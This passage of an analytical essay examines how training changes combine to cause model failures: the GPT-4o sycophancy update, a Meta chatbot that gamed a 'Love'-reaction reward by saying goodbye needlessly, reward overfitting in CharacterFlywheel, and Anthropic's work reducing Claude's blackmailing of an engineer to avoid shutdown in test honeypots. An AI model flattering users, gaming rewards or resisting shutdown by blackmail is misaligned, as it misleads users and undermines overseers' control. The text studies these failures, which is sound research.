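In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with users of the old one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that OpenAI had made many candidate models with slightly different recipes and put a handful through A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway because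 of the positive results from users.

### Changes that looked good on their own

In its "early assessment", OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the log-odds of a flattering answer against a candid one are −4 under the old recipe, so the model flatters users 1.8% of the time. Three changes each add 1.5 to the log-odds.

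| Changes in the model | Flattering answers |
| --- | --- |
| none | 1.8% |
| any one | 7.6% |
| any two | 26.9% |
| all three | 62.2% |

Each change alone adds 5.8 percentage points, so a team that added up the separate effects would expect a rate of about 19%. This forecast can fail even if the three changes don't affect one another's reward signals. Their effects add in log-odds, and the same step in log-odds changes the rate much more near 50% than near zero.

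A paired test could have detected the interaction. The most informative one would probably have crossed the new rating signal with the rest of the update, using four models:

- the old model
- the old recipe with the rating signal
- the rest of the update without the rating signal
- the full update

If OpenAI tested the rating signal separately on the old recipe, it already had every model except the third. In the example, the rating signal adds 5.8 points to the old recipe but 35 points to a model that already has the other two changes, so the interaction is about 30 points. Crossing the rating signal with memory alone would show an interaction of 13.5 points. But a team would have to know which pair to test, and an update with ten changes has 45 pairs.

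One-at-a-time tests can also find such a problem if they start from the combined system. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026 that involved a prompt rather than training. Anthropic had added a line to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, to make answers shorter. Several weeks of internal tests found no regressions, but the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Anthropic then used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the full prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic reverted the change four days after releasing it.

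Both the starting point and the evaluations had changed, so we can't tell which of them exposed the problem. The same ambiguity affects the GPT-4o case, but the lack of a good sycophancy measure was probably a bigger problem than the lack of a paired test. OpenAI tested the combined model, and it passed. It might also have passed a paired test that used the same measures. With a good measure of sycophancy, the team in the invented example would see a problem in the full model without a paired test, and would already see flattery increase fourfold after a single change.

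OpenAI later used another kind of check that could help here. Its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, and *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI compared the rewards for answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". A reward for a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI examined. Before training a new policy, a team could use every reward signal to score pairs of flattering and candid answers in the same way. This would show which signals reward flattery, though not how flattering the trained policy would become. OpenAI both removed that reward and filtered the training data, so its report doesn't show how much either repair achieved alone.

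### A slope on the wrong outcome

Even without an interaction, OpenAI could have reached the wrong conclusion. Its A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people give higher ratings to agreeable answers, a reward based on ratings can both make the model more sycophantic and improve its test results. The measured marginal effect would then be positive even though the model was getting worse.

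In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this at Meta. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart-shaped "Love". They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, changing only the weight on this reward, and compared them in a live A/B test.

| Weight on the Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
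| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most heavily optimised version had learned to say goodbye unnecessarily, because users often give a Love reaction at the end of a conversation. In one example, it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

Love reactions rose by about 9 or 10 points with each additional 0.1 of weight. Helpfulness fell by 4 points over the first 0.1 and by about 6 per 0.1 after that. A team that tracked only the reactions would see a steady benefit and no reason to stop increasing the weight. The paper's introduction describes the 28% increase as compatible with "maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with the 16% fall in helpfulness. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, so it is also a proxy.

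The reactions were also hard to measure precisely, because only about one answer in a thousand gets a Love reaction. Even with a million prompts per version, the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from roughly 1% to 19%. That interval assumes every prompt is independent, but prompts from the same user probably aren't, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

The reward model itself predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using it to decide whether to release a model, but only alongside separate checks for qualities such as helpfulness and safety.

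A live test can catch proxy failure when it measures something other than the score the developers optimised. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes fifteen versions of Meta's models for social chat. The process is explicitly local. The developers sample conversations around the current model, use reward models to estimate which direction increases engagement, and take a limited step. For version 12, the reward model scored the new answers above the old ones 70.7% of the time on user prompts, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

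Nie and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted the reward model. They now try to keep its preference for a new version below 65%, ideally around 60%, which in effect limits the size of each step. The next three versions improved engagement again, but three versions are too few to show that the limit was responsible. Testing for engagement would not necessarily have stopped the GPT-4o update, because HH made users more likely to return. A company can use engagement as gold reward only if engagement is its true aim.

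### What the accounts leave open

OpenAI published no blame shares or marginal effects, and no factorial experiment from which outsiders could calculate the interactions. It explained the shift only tentatively, saying that the rating signal "likely" amplified it and that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It gave no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, so we don't know the size of the loss.

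The published explanations also differ. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found a single cause, giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is closer to the company's first account than to its second, but a single cause and a harmful combination may be compatible. In the example with three changes, removing any one of them cuts flattery from 62% to 27%. A team that removed only the rating signal would see a large improvement and could easily call that signal the cause. It would see the same improvement if it removed either of the others instead, and the three improvements would add up to more than the total loss, as in the earlier example with three faults.

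The rollback doesn't settle the matter, because it reversed all the changes together. The restored version also had the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was GG, from late March, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. If an analyst used GG as the "no fault" reference point, the blame shares would leave out any sycophancy that GG already had.

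OpenAI could decide on a rollback without blame shares or slopes because it knew that the previous version was better and could restore it within a day. Deciding which changes to keep in the next update was harder, and estimates of each change's marginal effect on sycophancy would have helped.

### Choosing training data by its measured effect

Anthropic has published a case with enough detail to compare training changes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers call these scenarios honeypots because each one offers the model an unethical way to reach its goal. They added different data sets to the training of Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved.

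| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 22% |
| similar honeypots, with Claude behaving well | about 30 million | 15% |
| similar honeypots, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| more of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Better answers reduced misbehaviour by 12 points without a larger data set. Nearly tripling the data after that reduced it by only 2 more points. The advice data used one twenty-eighth as many tokens as the largest set of honeypots and achieved about the same result. The difference in cost may be smaller than the difference in tokens, because Claude drafted, reviewed and rewrote the advice conversations in several stages.

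Kutasov and colleagues also removed stages from this process to see which ones mattered. Without the stage that improved the prompts, misbehaviour was 2%, which was within the error bars of the full process. Without the final rewriting of the answers, it was 19%. They say that the rewriting alone accounts for a nineteenfold reduction, but the experiment measured its effect only with all the other stages in place and doesn't show what rewriting would achieve without them.

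The choice of outcome mattered here too. Training on scenarios like the honeypots reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots but not in a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The largest honeypot data set and the advice data did about equally well on the honeypots, but the model trained on the advice data had the best overall score in an older version of the broader assessment.

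In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effects of early training changes lasted through later reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller model and measured each one as reinforcement learning progressed. Three had first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. They report that the benefit of this early training lasted and interacted positively with reinforcement learning. No version had the improved conversation data without the documents, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the data and the documents interact.

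The case is only indirect evidence about proxy failure. The researchers think Claude misbehaved mainly because its safety training included almost no examples of tool use, and they found no sign that a faulty reward was responsible. They worked mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They have used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but they have no systematic evidence of how the effects change with model size.
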